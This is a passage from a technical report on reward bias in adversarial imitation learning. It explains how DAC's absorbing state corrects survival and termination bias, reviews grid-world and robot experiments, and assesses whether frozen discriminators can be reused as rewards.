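The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues discovered kept the survival bias because the bias also depends on the reward for the time after an episode ends. An agent that can end an episode weighs that reward against the rewards for continuing, and ordinary code sets it to zero whichever formula the programmer picks. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this with Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), in which the discriminator also scores the time after the end.

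Zero looks neutral, but each form of the reward reaches zero at a different value of D.

| Form | D at which the reward is zero | What a zero after the end amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | The expert never finishes |
| Negative | 1 | Only the expert finishes |
| Log-odds | 1/2 | Expert and imitator spend equal time there |

Under the positive form, finishing an episode therefore earns the reward for behavior unlike the expert's, even if every demonstration finishes in two steps. Under the log-odds form, zero is in the middle of the reward range, but it is still higher than the negative rewards that a poor imitator collects early in training. All three forms leave the reward after an episode ends at zero, however the expert's episodes end.

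The zero reward comes from a textbook convention that treats a finished episode as continuing forever in an absorbing state without reward, so that one formula for the return covers tasks that end and tasks that don't. In the abstract of the published version, Kostrikov and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the standard environment code. DAC keeps the absorbing state but doesn't assume its reward is zero.

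### The repair, step by step

1. The program takes each episode that ended in a terminal state, redirects the last step to an absorbing state s_a, and adds one more step from s_a to itself. It does this to the expert's recordings before training and to the imitator's episodes as they come in.
2. Every state description gets one extra number, an indicator that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. All other numbers in the absorbing state's description are 0.
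3. The discriminator trains on the extended episodes and scores the absorbing state like any other. The score is high if the expert finishes and the imitator doesn't, and low if only the imitator's episodes end.
4. The learning algorithm counts that score as a reward at every later step, for ever.

The return from the last ordinary step is therefore

r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a) + γ² · r(s_a) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

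At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the absorbing state's score has 99 times the weight of the score for the step that leads into it. All terminal states lead to the same absorbing state, so good and bad endings get the same absorbing-state score, which is a problem in environments that have both.

The program must not add the absorbing state to an episode that ended only because of a time limit. Suppose the expert in Hopper, the one-legged robot, is still running when the episode stops at step 1,000. If the program added the absorbing state to that recording, the state would appear in the expert's data, and the imitator would get a good reward for reaching it by falling over. If the program leaves the recording unchanged, the absorbing state appears only in the imitator's data, and D for that state drops towards 0. The positive form then gives a reward of zero after a fall, as ordinary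 code does, but here the demonstrations support that value. At the time limit itself, the algorithm estimates the rest of the return, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends.

### Two ways to compute an endless reward

A program can set the value of the absorbing state directly to r(s_a)/(1 − γ), or it can learn the value by bootstrapping, which estimates a state's value from the current estimate for the next state. The absorbing state is its own next state, so each update replaces the estimate V with r(s_a) + γV, and V approaches r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

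Kostrikov and colleagues chose bootstrapping because the closed formula was "much less stable". They don't explain the instability, but the factor of 99 is a plausible cause. If D for the absorbing state moves from 0.50 to 0.55 when the discriminator retrains, the positive form rises by 0.105, but the closed formula immediately adds 10.4 to the return of every final step. Bootstrapping needs about 69 full updates to cover half of that change, which smooths out the discriminator's fluctuations.

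Other researchers report the opposite. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) adopted DAC's learned reward for the absorbing state but used the closed formula to make the implementation more stable. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly between obstacles at high speed and found that bootstrapping the absorbing state often caused instability because so many flights end at a goal or in a collision.

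The drone result can be reconciled with DAC's. Kim and colleagues build on *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023), which learns the values of actions directly from demonstrations, without a separate discriminator. *LS-IQ* fixes the absorbing state's reward at the top of the reward range for the expert's data and at the bottom for the imitator's. The closed formula then multiplies a constant, so the absorbing state's value doesn't fluctuate. Al-Hafez and colleagues also prove that for a given reward, the closed formula and bootstrapping converge to the same values, so the choice between them affects only how smoothly training reaches them. Arnob's report does conflict with DAC's, because its rewards came from a network that was still learning. But Arnob also used a different discriminator and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, either of which could account for the difference.

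### The three-state loop with the correction

The loop from the previous section shows how the correction changes the returns. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, and the imitator steps back once before finishing. The calculation below is the author's own and uses discounted occupancies at γ = 0.99 instead of shares of recorded pairs, so the uncorrected returns differ slightly from the earlier ones.

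| Step | Expert's occupancy | Loop's occupancy | D | Positive form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.980 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| Absorbing state | 98.010 | 96.060 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | |

Without the last row, the expert's route returns 1.11 and the loop 1.49. With it, the expert's route returns 70.03 and the loop 69.05. The loop still earns 0.39 more on the ordinary steps, but it reaches the absorbing state two steps later and so earns 1.37 less there. An agent that circles forever collects 20.5 in either case, which is far more than the other two routes return without the last row and far less than they return with it.

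The order flips because every policy now has a total occupancy of 100, as in Ho and Ermon's endless episodes, so subtracting log 2 from every reward lowers every return by the same amount. With the best possible discriminator, the reward after subtraction is positive wherever the expert goes more often than the imitator and negative wherever it goes less often. The expert's lead in return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the expert's occupancy minus the imitator's. The two factors in each product always have the same sign, so the expert's return can't fall below the current imitator's. The same argument works for any reward formula that rises with D. Without the absorbing state, the total occupancy is 1.99 for the expert and 3.94 for the loop, so the subtraction lowers their returns by 1.38 and 2.73, and the argument fails.

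DAC's implementation only approximates this. It stores one absorbing step per episode and draws stored steps at random, so the absorbing state makes up far less of the discriminator's training samples than the 98% it makes up of the expert's occupancy. Computing D from shares of stored steps instead gives returns of 97.71 for the expert and 96.37 for the loop. The expert's return is still higher here, but the general argument no longer guarantees it.

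The correction also helps the negative form, where a reward of zero after the episode ends favors ending early rather than continuing. In the variant with a pit in place of the goal, the expert keeps moving between the two states, and D is 1/2 for both moves. Without the correction, surviving for ten steps earned more than jumping into the pit only if D for the jump was below 0.0025. With it, an agent that jumps also receives log D at every later step. If the ten steps are only a time limit, and the jump and the absorbing state share the same D, surviving earns more whenever that D is below 1/2, which a neural network can achieve much more easily than a value below 0.0025.

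### Robot arms, AIRL and a separate gain in speed

To test whether the correction stops an agent from stalling, Kostrikov and colleagues built two tasks in which the agent should finish quickly. Hopper is unsuitable for this test because longer episodes are better there. In both new tasks, a simulated Kuka robot arm stands at a table with three blocks. In Kuka-Reach it has to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and in Kuka-PushNext it has to push one block until it lies next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand-held controller.

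With the positive form and no correction, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour. A shortage of data probably wasn't the reason, since GAIL can learn to control several walking robots from four thinned-out recordings, and the arm had all 600 in full. DAC learned the tasks quickly, even though the human demonstrations were noisy and not always efficient. However, DAC may also have used a different reward formula. The paper's listing of the algorithm uses the log-odds form, and if the arm experiments did too, some of the improvement could come from that change.

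Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) tests the correction with the log-odds form by putting AIRL's discriminator into DAC and training with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. It concludes that the log-odds form needs the correction too. It shows the comparison as learning curves, without final scores.

Al-Hafez and colleagues found a related failure in a toy task. A point starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. The episode ends if the point enters a red area, which the expert never does. IQ-Learn, the method they set out to improve, assigns a value of zero to the time after the episode ends. This penalised the red area too little, and the agent did not reach the goal consistently. With the corrected value, the agent solved the task.

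DAC's other contribution is to reuse the imitator's data, which GAIL discards after each round. DAC stores every step and keeps learning from it with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data that earlier policies collected. Whenever DAC draws a stored step, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. Across the simulated robots, this reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten on average. DAC outperformed GAIL on every robot within the first million steps.

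The discriminator trains on the same stored data from earlier versions of the imitator. In theory, the algorithm should reweight old steps to match the current imitator's behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues left out the weights because they are hard to estimate and the method worked without them.

### What half a million trained agents showed

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of the correction. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward form and whether to use DAC's absorbing state, and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn settings on ten tasks. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents trained with it, which estimates the best score a user would get after trying about 13 random combinations of the other settings.

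In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer episodes correlate with better behaviour. Four involve walking or hopping robots that can fall, and the fifth involves a robot hand that can drop a pen. On these tasks, the positive form did much better than the other two without the absorbing state, but adding that state removed the advantage. Orsini and colleagues infer that bias in the reward, more than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning. They call the absorbing state crucial wherever episodes vary in length, and their best overall configuration includes it.

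The study covers only one direction of the bias. None of the five tasks rewards an agent for finishing early, so the results show that the correction removes an undeserved advantage of the positive form, but not that it stops agents from stalling. The robot-arm tasks are better evidence that it does. The study scored the imitators during training and did not train new agents on the finished discriminators.

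The three reward forms still performed differently after the correction removed the bias. With demonstrations from trained agents, the log-odds form did best in every environment, the negative form was only marginally worse, and the positive form lagged on the humanoid and pen tasks. With human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, the positive form did best.

The human demonstrators decided when they were finished, whereas the agent always acted for exactly 200 steps, so the agent may have been unable to match the recordings. The log-odds form corresponds to a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the agent visits even one state that the expert never visits, while the positive form corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when a perfect match is impossible, but they caution against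 generalizing from two environments.

### Who still uses the correction

Researchers have not settled on whether to include the absorbing state. Arulkumaran and Lillrank left it out of their comparison of imitation methods and relied on the log-odds form of the reward, reasoning that Kostrikov and colleagues had found the absorbing state important for tasks like reaching a target, whereas their own four tasks were all locomotion. Their GAIL agent then scored 13 on Hopper, while behavioural cloning scored 1,006. Such a low score would fit a robot that falls almost at once, as termination bias predicts. But the bias can't be the whole explanation, because AIRL, with the same form of reward, reached 445 on Hopper, and GAIL also failed badly on Half-Cheetah, whose episodes almost always run to full length.

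Chirra and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated robots fixed-length episodes, which makes the correction unnecessary, and the imitation library requires them by default. Kim and colleagues (2025) kept a reward for the absorbing state but set it by hand. With the original values of +2 for the expert's endings and −2 for the imitator's, the drone received high rewards at the end of a flight even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, so they lowered the +2 to 0. In the densest test forest, their drone flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for the unmodified method. They also switched to the closed formula at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

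*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a remedy for robot manipulation tasks in which success ends the episode. Positive rewards would lead the agent to prolong the episode and never complete the task, so the program computes an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracts it, making every reward negative. This deliberately replaces survival bias with termination bias. Termination bias suits a task that can only end in success, but if a task also ends when the robot drops an object, it would encourage the robot to drop it. Kostrikov and colleagues designed DAC so that users would not need to know in advance which bias a task calls for.

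### What the corrected reward contains at a perfect match

The argument that the expert never scores below the imitator doesn't establish how large the gap is, and the gap is zero when the imitator matches the expert. Both then visit every state-action pair equally often and reach the absorbing state equally early, so D is 1/2 at the absorbing state as well as at the pairs they visit. The table gives returns on the three-state map in this case, under the positive form. The data still don't determine D for the step back, so the columns show returns for three possible values.

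| Policy | No correction, D = 1/2 everywhere | Corrected, D = 1/2 everywhere | Corrected, D = 0 for the step back | Corrected, D = 0.8 for the step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 1.38 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| One extra lap | 2.73 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Circling for ever | 69.3 | 69.3 | 34.8 | 114.9 |

If the score is one half everywhere, the correction removes the bias towards circling but adds no information about what the expert wanted. A new agent trained on this frozen reward therefore has no preference between circling and going to the goal. Any preference has to come from the score of the step back, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

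DAC's stored data can make the learned score more useful. If half of the stored episodes follow the loop and half follow the expert's route, D stays at 0 for the step back, and a new agent trained on the frozen score would go straight to the goal.

Reusing a corrected discriminator also requires extending the new agent's episodes with the absorbing state. Without this extension, the time after an episode ends is again worth zero, and the returns go back to those in the first column. With it, a Hopper agent no longer learns to stand from a constant score, so a constant score can't be mistaken for a learned reward.

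## Grid worlds in which an episode can end in several ways

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) adds the same absorbing state to every finished episode, whether the agent succeeded or failed. Rohit Jena, Siddharth Agrawal and Katia Sycara argue in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) that this makes DAC unsuitable for tasks with both good and bad endings, and that the log-odds form of the reward works better without an absorbing state. They tested this in MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds in which an agent walks between squares, picks up objects and opens doors.

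| Task | What the expert does | What ends the episode, apart from a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Walks to a goal square | Reaching the goal |
| DoorKey | Picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal | Reaching the goal |
| GoToDoor | Opens the red door out of four | Opening any door |
| RedBlueDoors | Opens the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door, whether or not the red one is open |
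| DistShift | Crosses a room with lava to reach the goal | Reaching the goal or touching lava |

The imitators learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. Positions and colours changed between episodes, so the imitators could not succeed just by memorising a route. For comparison, the researchers trained agents without demonstrations on a constant reward, which they obtained by fixing D at 0.5. They used three random seeds for each method and recorded 20 test episodes per seed.

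### Success rates

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive form, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant −log 0.5 (+0.693) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative form, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant log 0.5 (−0.693) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
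| Log-odds form, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive form of the reward, the agents almost never succeeded, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Using a trained discriminator and 1,000 demonstrations worked little better than using a constant reward.

Agents trained with a constant negative reward solved Empty every time without demonstrations. Reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalty there, so the sign of the reward is all the agent needs. The same is true in DoorKey, but the success rate was only 0.25, probably because an agent that starts by acting at random rarely finds the key, the door and the goal in one episode. In RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to stop the penalty is to open the blue door straight away, and the agents never succeeded.

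For GoToDoor, the success rate under the constant negative reward is 0.25 in the paper's text but 0.38 in its table. The text attributes the 0.25 to the agent going to the nearest door, which is red one time in four. If the 60 test episodes were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 0.25 would score 0.38 or more only about 2% of the time. The paper does not explain the difference.

Compared with the constant reward, the learned negative form raised the success rate by 0.20 in DistShift, 0.55 in GoToDoor (using the table's figure), 0.75 in DoorKey and 0.83 in RedBlueDoors, but made no difference in Empty. The agents therefore learned a good deal from the discriminator in four of the five tasks.

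The negative form may succeed partly because the episodes are short. Suppose the red door is ten steps away, a wrong door is five steps away, and D is 1/2 for every step except opening the wrong door. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent prefers the red door as long as D for opening the wrong one is below about 0.017, which a network can plausibly learn from 1,000 demonstrations. If the red door were 100 steps away, D would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹.

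The log-odds form had the highest success rate in every task, sometimes tied with others, but its lead over the negative form is less certain than the paper suggests. The ± figure beside each rate, as in 0.83 ± 0.37, matches the spread of single episodes scored 1 or 0, not the uncertainty of the average. Even with 60 independent episodes, the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 in RedBlueDoors could easily be due to chance, and episodes from the same trained agent are not independent. The positive form's failure is far too large to be due to chance.

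### The argument from an idealised discriminator

Jena and colleagues explain the positive form's failure with an imaginary discriminator that gives a reward of R whenever the agent does what the expert would do, and zero otherwise. Suppose the agent has followed the expert up to the last step. Finishing earns R. If the agent instead alternates between a wrong action and a right one for ever, it earns

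0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping earns more than R if γ is above 0.618, the same threshold as in the three-state loop when the expert's two steps earn equal rewards. At γ = 0.99, looping earns about 50R.

For the log-odds form, they assume that a wrong action costs R. Looping then earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

which is negative for every discount factor, so finishing is always better. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than finishing, because the agent loses R on its last step instead of gaining it.

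The algebra is correct, but it depends on the penalty being as large as the reward. If a right action earns a and a wrong one costs b, looping beats finishing whenever

b < (γ + γ² − 1) · a.

At γ = 0.99 the bracket is 0.97, so looping earns more than finishing even when the penalty is only 4% smaller than the reward. For example, a discriminator might give right actions a D of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. It classifies both correctly, but the log-odds rewards are +2.20 and −1.39, so looping earns about 39.6 while finishing earns 2.20.

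A trained discriminator also does not give the expert's actions a steady positive reward. The log-odds reward shrinks to zero as the imitator improves, and before that it can be negative even for a correct action. In the three-state loop with discounted visits, the expert's first step has a D of 0.336, so its reward is −0.68.

The form's good results in the grid worlds probably depend on the discriminator continuing to learn. When an imitator starts looping, the steps in the loop become more common in its data, and the discriminator lowers their score. A frozen discriminator cannot do this, so a new agent could keep gaining 2.20 for every right action and losing only 1.39 for every wrong one.

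### One absorbing state for success and failure

DAC's success rate in GoToDoor was 0.26, about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the shared absorbing state. The expert's episodes all end at the red door, but the description of the absorbing state doesn't include the door's colour, so an agent that opens a green door gets the same reward afterwards as one that opens the red door. If most of the return comes from that state, the agent may not learn to distinguish the doors.

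However, Kostrikov and colleagues keep the discriminator's reward for the last real step, and that reward does depend on the door. For the reason given in the previous section, the expert's return under an ideal discriminator also cannot be lower than the current imitator's, no matter how many ways an episode can end.

In practice, the difference in return between the doors may be too small. Suppose an agent using the positive form is standing at a wrong door, and the red one is five steps further away. Opening the wrong door has a D of 0, and every step towards and through the red one has a D of 1/2. If D for the absorbing state is also 1/2, going to the red door earns only 0.69 more, out of a total of 69.3. If D for the absorbing state rises above about 0.57, opening the wrong door becomes better, because the agent collects the absorbing state's higher reward five steps sooner. D can easily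 rise that far while the imitator still wanders and finishes later than the expert. Once the imitator starts finishing too early, the discriminator should lower the absorbing state's score again, so slow or unstable learning seems more likely than permanent failure.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of multiple endings. In DoorKey, where the goal is the only ending, DAC still reached only 0.83, while the learned negative form and the log-odds form reached 1.00. Something other than multiple endings must have lowered DAC's score there, and it could also explain much of DAC's shortfall in RedBlueDoors (0.70) and DistShift (0.76). Only the GoToDoor result clearly stands out, and it comes from three trained agents.

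Jena and colleagues also reimplemented DAC for these tests. The original learns from stored data, but their version learns only from the current policy's data, to make the comparison with GAIL fairer. It learned more slowly than GAIL, and they suggested that the absorbing state's reward was hard to learn. They don't state which reward formula it used. Testing the log-odds form with and without the absorbing state would have separated the effects of the two changes. Orsini and colleagues later made that comparison, but only on tasks whose episodes end early when the agent fails.

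Another objection in the paper is that DAC requires changes to the environment, which may not be possible. Extending the recorded episodes avoids those changes, as long as the program can distinguish a terminal state from a time limit.

### Later tests and other remedies

The log-odds form did worse elsewhere. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five expert recordings and five random seeds. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, GAIL with the log-odds form scored about 0.01 on Ant and zero on Hopper and Walker2d, three robots whose episodes end when they fall. On Half-Cheetah and Reacher, where falling isn't a problem, it scored 1.11 and 0.91. The positive form scored at least 0.91 on all six tasks. Chirra and colleagues found that the log-odds form had a similar weakness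 on miniature Atari games.

Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, but these tasks can't settle the question because none of them rewards the agent for ending an episode quickly. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the log-odds form did poorly with PPO, the algorithm Jena and colleagues used, but very well with TD3, which reuses old data. The sign of the reward doesn't fully explain the results either, since e^D, which is always positive, failed on Ant.

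Kim and colleagues met a problem much like the one in GoToDoor with drone flights that ended either at the goal or in a collision. The absorbing state's reward depended on whether the expert or the imitator had produced the flight, not on how the flight ended. Results improved when they lowered the expert's value to zero, which supports the objection to a shared absorbing state, though their method has no separate discriminator.

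A more direct remedy would be to give different endings different absorbing states. A program could keep the description of the last real state and add the indicator to it, whereas DAC sets the rest of the absorbing state's description to zero. An absorbing state with a green door open would then appear only in the imitator's data, and its D would fall towards zero. Under the positive form, with D at 1/2 for the red door and its absorbing state, the advantage of opening the red door over a green one in the same number of steps would grow from 0.69 to 69.3. This is the author's own suggestion, which Jena and colleagues did not test. It would also make memorisation more harmful, because a discriminator that recognised only the recorded endings would penalise a new successful one forever.

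In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues multiply the discriminator's reward by a second score that measures how close a state-action pair is to the expert's data. To compute this score, which doesn't depend on the imitator, they train a network on the demonstrations to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error is small near the demonstrations and tends to be larger elsewhere, and a larger error gives a lower score.

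The Lunar Lander experiment used ten human demonstrations of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The human expert's average return was 254. Ordinary GAIL scored 258 when a crash ended the episode, but 170 when every episode ran to the time limit, because it sometimes hovered over the goal instead of landing. The best version of the new method scored 263 in the first setting and 257 in the second.

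Wang and colleagues attribute the hovering to survival bias, but in episodes of equal length the agent gains no extra steps by hovering. Their measurements suggest another cause. At the goal, GAIL scored switching the engines off only slightly higher than other actions, while the new method scored it much higher. They still saw agents alternate between hovering and landing during training, and describe their method as a partial solution.

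### Choosing a task for testing a frozen discriminator

Jena and colleagues scored agents whose discriminators were still learning, and did not train new agents on frozen ones. But their constant-reward rows show which tasks would make a useful test. In Empty, an agent trained on a frozen discriminator with the negative form could reach a success rate of 1.00 even if the discriminator had learned nothing. In RedBlueDoors, neither constant reward led to success, so a high success rate there would be much better evidence that the discriminator's score contains information about the task. Freire and colleagues' pair of early-termination tasks offers another check, because a constant reward that succeeds in one fails in the other.

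The log-odds form still needs such a check, because it gives exactly zero only if D is exactly 1/2. If a frozen discriminator returned 0.48 everywhere, the reward would be about −0.08 per step, and a new agent would still have a reason to reach the goal quickly in Empty. If it returned 0.52, the reward would be about +0.08 per step, and the agent would have a reason to avoid the goal.

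## Trained discriminators frozen and used again

In the appendix on how they trained AIRL, Fu and colleagues note that a reward taken from the end of adversarial training is hard to optimise from scratch. The reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy and overfits to samples from the current round, so it explains behaviour only close to the current policy. To reduce this effect, they also trained the discriminator against samples from the previous 20 rounds. They did this for both AIRL and GAN-GCL, so the rewards they transferred to the shifted maze and the disabled ant were trained this way. They do not report results without the older samples.

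### Why a new agent gets poor guidance

Suppose a simulated humanoid has learned to walk with GAIL. Its early falls and stumbles are no longer in the training data, so the discriminator's scores for them drift, like the score of the unused action C in the earlier example.

A new agent stumbles and falls at first. To improve, it needs a score that is higher when it takes two steps before falling than when it takes one, but the frozen discriminator last trained on such cases hundreds of rounds before its training ended.

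The earlier one-state example, where the expert picks action A 90% of the time and B 10%, shows how much old samples help. Suppose the imitator starts at 50% A, gains one percentage point per round until it reaches 90%, and stays there. The table gives the gap in log-odds between A and B under the best possible discriminator. The calculation is original to this report.

| Rounds since the imitator reached 90% | Trained on current round | Trained on last 20 rounds | Trained on all rounds |
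|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

A discriminator trained on past imitators still ranks A above B when the current imitator matches the expert. If it trains only on data from the last 20 rounds, the ranking lasts for only 20 rounds. Ho and Ermon's typical runs of 25 million pairs took 500 rounds, so a 20-round window would have covered the last 4% of training. Keeping all the data preserves the ranking for much longer, but the gap between their scores then depends on how long the imitator spent at each stage.

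In AIRL, old samples also distort the learned reward if the classifier's formula still uses the current imitator's probabilities. In the first row of the table, the 20-round window would widen the gap in AIRL's reward from 2.20 to 2.98. A new agent with an entropy bonus of weight one would then pick A 95% of the time instead of 90%. The ranking would still be correct, which matters more than the size of the gap for most purposes.

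### Motion priors with the old imitator still in place

Computer animators use discriminators to make simulated characters move naturally. The discriminator learns to recognise recorded motion, and the character's reward combines the discriminator's score with a reward for a task, such as reaching a target. The original method, *AMP* (2021), trains the discriminator together with the policy, so each new task needs the motion recordings again.

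*ASE* (2022) describes an attempt to avoid this by freezing the discriminator. According to the earlier work on motion priors that it cites, policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks and move unnaturally. The remedy was to keep part of the old imitator as well.

Training has two stages. In the first, a low-level policy controls the joints of a humanoid with a sword and shield. It receives a code that selects a skill, and its reward is the positive form of the discriminator's reward plus a bonus for making the code recognisable from the motion. The recordings were 187 clips totalling about half an hour, and training used more than 10 billion samples.

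In the second stage, a new high-level policy learns each task. Six times a second, it chooses a skill code, which the low-level policy from the first stage turns into movement. Its reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and the frozen discriminator's −log(1−D). The discriminator term mainly discourages abrupt switches between skills, which make the character jitter. According to *ASE*, the low-level policy restricts the character's movements enough to largely prevent the high-level policy from exploiting the frozen discriminator.

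This fits the forgetting explanation. The new high-level policy starts with movements that the old imitator already produces, so it rarely reaches the parts of the state space where the discriminator's score has drifted. But the experiment still depends on the old imitator, and a reusable reward has to work without it. This makes the experiment a weaker test than retraining in the original environment, since the frozen score is only used to choose among behaviours that are mostly good already.

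The published scores do not show how much the frozen discriminator contributed. They measure task success rather than how natural the motion looks, and the comparison varies the low-level policy, not the discriminator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-stage method scored 0.75 for reaching a target with the sword, against 0.56 for policies trained from scratch on the task alone. Those policies scored higher on the other four tasks, often by moving unnaturally.

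Other researchers keep training the discriminator. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk and trot from two seconds of dog motion. To move it from flat ground to gentle waves up to 3 centimetres high, they started from the trained policy but kept updating the discriminator, and raised the number of updates per round to four for stability.

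### A reward that keeps its values at a perfect match

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) write in *f-IRL* that the reward from adversarial imitation "cannot be used for training a new policy from scratch". They wanted a reward that could be used this way, so their method keeps the reward in a separate network and trains a discriminator only to measure mismatch.

Each round has three steps.

1. An agent with an entropy bonus trains on the current reward r(s), which depends only on the state.
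2. A discriminator learns to separate the expert's states from the agent's. Its output gives the ratio of visits, u(s) = D/(1−D).
3. The program adjusts the reward network, raising the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent does.

The third step follows the slope of the mismatch between the two state distributions:

slope = 1/(αT) · cov( Σ_t h(u(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r(s_t) )

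Here T is the length of a trajectory, α is the weight of the agent's entropy bonus, ∇r is the change in reward per unit change in the network's weights, and cov is the covariance across the agent's trajectories. The function h depends on the measure of mismatch. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL also uses, h(u) = −log(1+u).

When the agent matches the expert, u is 1 in every state. The first sum is then the same for every trajectory, so the covariance is zero and the f-IRL reward stops changing. In GAIL, by contrast, a perfect match makes the reward itself flat.

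Ni and colleagues tested this by training new agents from scratch to convergence on the finished rewards, each learned from a single expert recording. The table gives the new agents' true return as a fraction of the expert's. f-IRL's results are averaged over three measures of mismatch. MaxEnt IRL is an older maximum-entropy method that also stores its reward in a separate network.

| Source of the frozen reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
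|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

MaxEnt IRL and f-IRL both clearly pass the test of retraining in the original environment. Episode length does not explain the Hopper result, because a robot that only stood still would earn about 0.28 of this expert's return. f-IRL did no better overall than MaxEnt IRL, so the choice of mismatch measure matters less than storing the reward separately.

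The result for AIRL is weak evidence against the method. Its imitator reached only 0.19 of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah during training, so the reward had never produced good behaviour. Ni and colleagues also trained AIRL with soft actor-critic, and Zhang and colleagues later found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly when learned with that algorithm. The comparison does not include GAIL.

A GAIL discriminator does appear in another of their experiments, in which a point moves around a square room. Ni and colleagues first learned rewards for visiting every part of the room equally often. They then gave a new agent a goal that was hard to find, with distracting rewards on the way, and added the old reward as a hint:

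r_task + λ(γ · r_old(s′) − r_old(s))

The rewards from f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL rose with distance from the starting corner, which makes sense because an agent needs more reward to visit distant places. The scores from GAIL's discriminator formed a different pattern, which would not lead an agent to cover the room evenly. f-IRL's reward helped the new agent over a wider range of settings, though the results appear as a heat map without numerical values.

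This is a mild test of the discriminator because the hint is a form of shaping, so even a bad hint does not change which policy is best. A constant score of 0.693 would add only about −0.007λ to every step at γ = 0.99, and the agent would learn much as it would without a hint. The experiment shows that GAIL's score was a poor guide for exploration, but it does not show what an agent would do if that score were its whole reward.

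Ni and colleagues also retrained agents on the disabled ant from Fu and colleagues' experiment. Agents trained on the f-IRL reward had a return of 141.1 and those trained on the MaxEnt IRL reward 145.5, a little under half of the 315.5 for the true reward. Both rewards therefore partly transfer to changed dynamics. The paper lists AIRL at 130.3, the same figure as in Fu and colleagues' results, so the small differences may come from the implementations. Its figure for GAIL, −29.9, is Fu and colleagues' score for GAIL's old policy in the maze, not on the ant.

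### Rewards fitted to the demonstrations alone

f-IRL keeps its reward after training but still needs an agent to learn it. A more direct way to avoid dependence on an imitator is to fit the reward to the demonstrations and nothing else. The score then has no imitator's visits in its formula, so it cannot flatten as an imitator improves or drift as old imitators leave the data. Ni and colleagues mention one such method, random expert distillation, which estimates which states and actions the expert's data cover and uses that estimate as a fixed reward.

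Behavioural cloning can also supply the reward. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume, as AIRL's theory does, that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The log-probability of the expert's actions is then the true reward plus shaping, and they prove that the difference in return between any two policies is the same under this shaped reward as under the true one. They therefore clone the expert and use the clone's log-probability, log π_BC(a|s), as the initial reward, so one round of supervised learning gives them both a policy and a reward.

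If the clone is exact, this is the reward that state-action AIRL reaches at the end of adversarial training, but it requires no imitator.

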